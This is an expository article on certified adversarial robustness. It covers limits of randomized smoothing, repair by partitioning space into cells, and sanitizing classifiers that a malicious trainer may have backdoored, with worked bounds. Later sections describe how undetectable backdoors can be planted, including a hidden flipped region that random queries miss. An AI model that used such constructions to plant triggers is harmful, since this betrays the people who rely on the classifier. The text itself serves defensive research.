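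For the same image size and r = 8/255, this minimum is 0.61 per coordinate, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of 5.2, which would overwhelm the image. The limit applies to every certificate that relies only on the size of the majority, regardless of computing time.

### Repair by cutting space into cells

A smoothed classifier's answer can be stable but wrong. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) gives an example with two discs of radius 1 in the plane, centered at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), one for each class. The original classifier outputs −1 on the left disc and +1 everywhere else, so it makes no errors on the data. Once σ exceeds about 0.85, most noisy copies of any point in the left disc land outside that disc. The smoothed classifier then always outputs +1 and is wrong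 on half of the data.

Weighting the votes by the density of the data fixes this example but not others. Głuch and Urbanke construct data in n dimensions with one small, dense cluster surrounded by exponentially many sparser ones. A classifier that errs only on the dense cluster has an error of at most e^(−0.01n). But the dense cluster outweighs its neighbors in the vote, so the smoothed classifier errs on at least a quarter of the data.

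Suppose the two classes are more than s apart. One way to repair a trained classifier f is to divide space into cells of diameter at most s and give every point in a cell the answer that f gives most often on the data in that cell. An error in one cell then doesn't affect distant points. Each cell contains data from only one class, so its answer is wrong only if f errs on at least half of the data there. The new ordinary error is therefore at most twice the old one. An adversary can change the answer only by moving a point into another cell.

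The loss of radius comes from points near the walls. Take a grid of cubes with side s/√n, which have diameter s, and shift it at random. Each coordinate of x is within distance r′ of a wall with probability 2r′√n/s, so the probability that any of them is can reach 2n^1.5·r′/s. To keep this below α, the gap s has to be 2n^1.5·r′/α. With that gap some classifier is robust at radius s/2, so

γ = n^1.5/α.

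For 784 pixels and α = 0.1, γ is about 220,000.

Carving balls of a random radius out of the space in random order gives a better partition, which reduces γ to order n/α. If the data lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface, k replaces n. The theorem also covers overlapping classes. It bounds the new classifier's robust error at r/γ by twice the best possible robust error at r, plus twice the ordinary error of f, plus a term of order α.

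The repaired classifier is not always efficient, because the method needs unlabeled data in every cell that matters, and the number of cells can grow exponentially with n. Sampling points uniformly inside a cell would avoid this, but f may behave very differently away from the data, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

Głuch and Urbanke argue that a loss of order n is sometimes close to optimal. Their example has two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3, one for each class. They compare the repaired classifier with the most robust classifier that has the same ordinary error as f, and estimate that the region within distance t of that classifier's errors grows like (1 + t)^n. The region grows much more slowly than that unless the errors are extremely rare. In 784 dimensions, a classifier whose errors form a single cap containing 1% of the data has a robust error of 10% at radius 0.043,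 whereas the estimate would give more than 100%. The region grows substantially over distances of about 1/√n, not 1/n, so the example does not rule out reducing the loss to about √n.

Głuch and Urbanke achieve a loss of order √n against an oblivious adversary, who knows f and the algorithm but not the random positions of the walls. This adversary has to choose a direction without knowing where the nearest wall is, so it can't head straight for it. Głuch and Urbanke leave open whether the loss of order n can be reduced when the adversary knows the walls.

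### Reject the classifier or repair it

The buyer of a classifier may also be unable to trust whoever trained it. As Alam and Saalmann explain, Goldwasser and others proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. The trainer can then control the classifier's answer by making small changes to an input. The buyer therefore needs a repair that works without finding the backdoor.

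*Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry* (Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a bank that buys a classifier for loan applications. The paper's algorithm can query the classifier f at any point and draw samples from the data. It must either reject f or return a classifier g that agrees with f on almost all of the data and has small boundary volume. It must not reject f if f belongs to a specified class, such as classifiers with small boundary volume. The guarantee requires no assumption about the data distribution.

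According to the abstract of the talk at STOC 2026, a conference on theoretical computer science, the share of the data on which g may differ from f depends on the size of the boundary for classifiers with small boundaries, and no algorithm can make it arbitrarily small. If the boundary is also smooth, the algorithm can make this share arbitrarily small. The results also apply to halfspaces and polynomial threshold functions (PTFs).

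Lange and colleagues report a √n-factor loss in perturbation radius. Zampetakis and colleagues show that this loss is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors, when nothing is known about the data.

Randomized smoothing suggests where the √n comes from. Suppose f gives the same answer everywhere within r of x. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate has length about σ√n, so the noisy copies of x stay within r only if σ is at most about r/√n. For n = 784 and σ = r/33, all 100,000 copies almost certainly stay within r, and their unanimous vote certifies a radius of 3.81σ, or r/8.7. For a color image of 224 × 224 pixels, the same number of copies certifies only r/103.

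In this example f is already robust at the full r, but the buyer cannot confirm it with a reasonable number of queries. Suppose a trainer chooses a hyperplane at distance t from x in a random direction and reverses f's answers in the part of the ball beyond it. A random query inside the ball lands in this part with probability at most e^(−nt²/(2r²)). For n = 784 and t = r/5, 100,000 queries all miss it with probability above 98%, but the trainer can reach it with a perturbation of size r/5.

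Neither the abstract nor the summary by Lange and colleagues specifies whether the √n lower bound limits running time or the number of queries. A shortage of samples alone cannot explain the bound, because with unlimited queries and time an algorithm could exhaustively search the ball around each sampled point and, if few balls contained both labels, return f unchanged with no loss of radius. The hidden region suggests a bound on queries, which would hold without any assumption like P ≠ NP.

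### Repairs that use the structure of the data

Repair, like learning, can avoid the loss of radius under stronger assumptions. Alam and Saalmann describe a method for data whose correct outputs are the values of a polynomial of degree k over a finite field. To correct the model's output at an input, the user draws a random line through the input, queries the model at k + 1 other points on the line and interpolates. Each of these points is uniformly random on its own, so if the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(k + 1)) of all inputs, all k + 1 answers are correct with probability at least 2/3. Repeating this with new lines gives the correct value at any chosen input with high probability, however far the trainer moved that input. Goldwasser and others extended the idea to polynomials over the real numbers.

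When the data are Gaussian, Lange and colleagues' learner can repair a classifier at the full radius. The user labels fresh Gaussian points with the suspect classifier and trains a replacement on them, which takes as long as learning from scratch. The replacement has boundary volume of order Kr even if the original was fragile. It keeps most of the original's predictions if the original is close to some classifier whose boundary volume is at most Kr at every r. A backdoor trigger of size r can change the replacement's answer on only a fraction of order Kr of the inputs, though the answers on those inputs may still be wrong.
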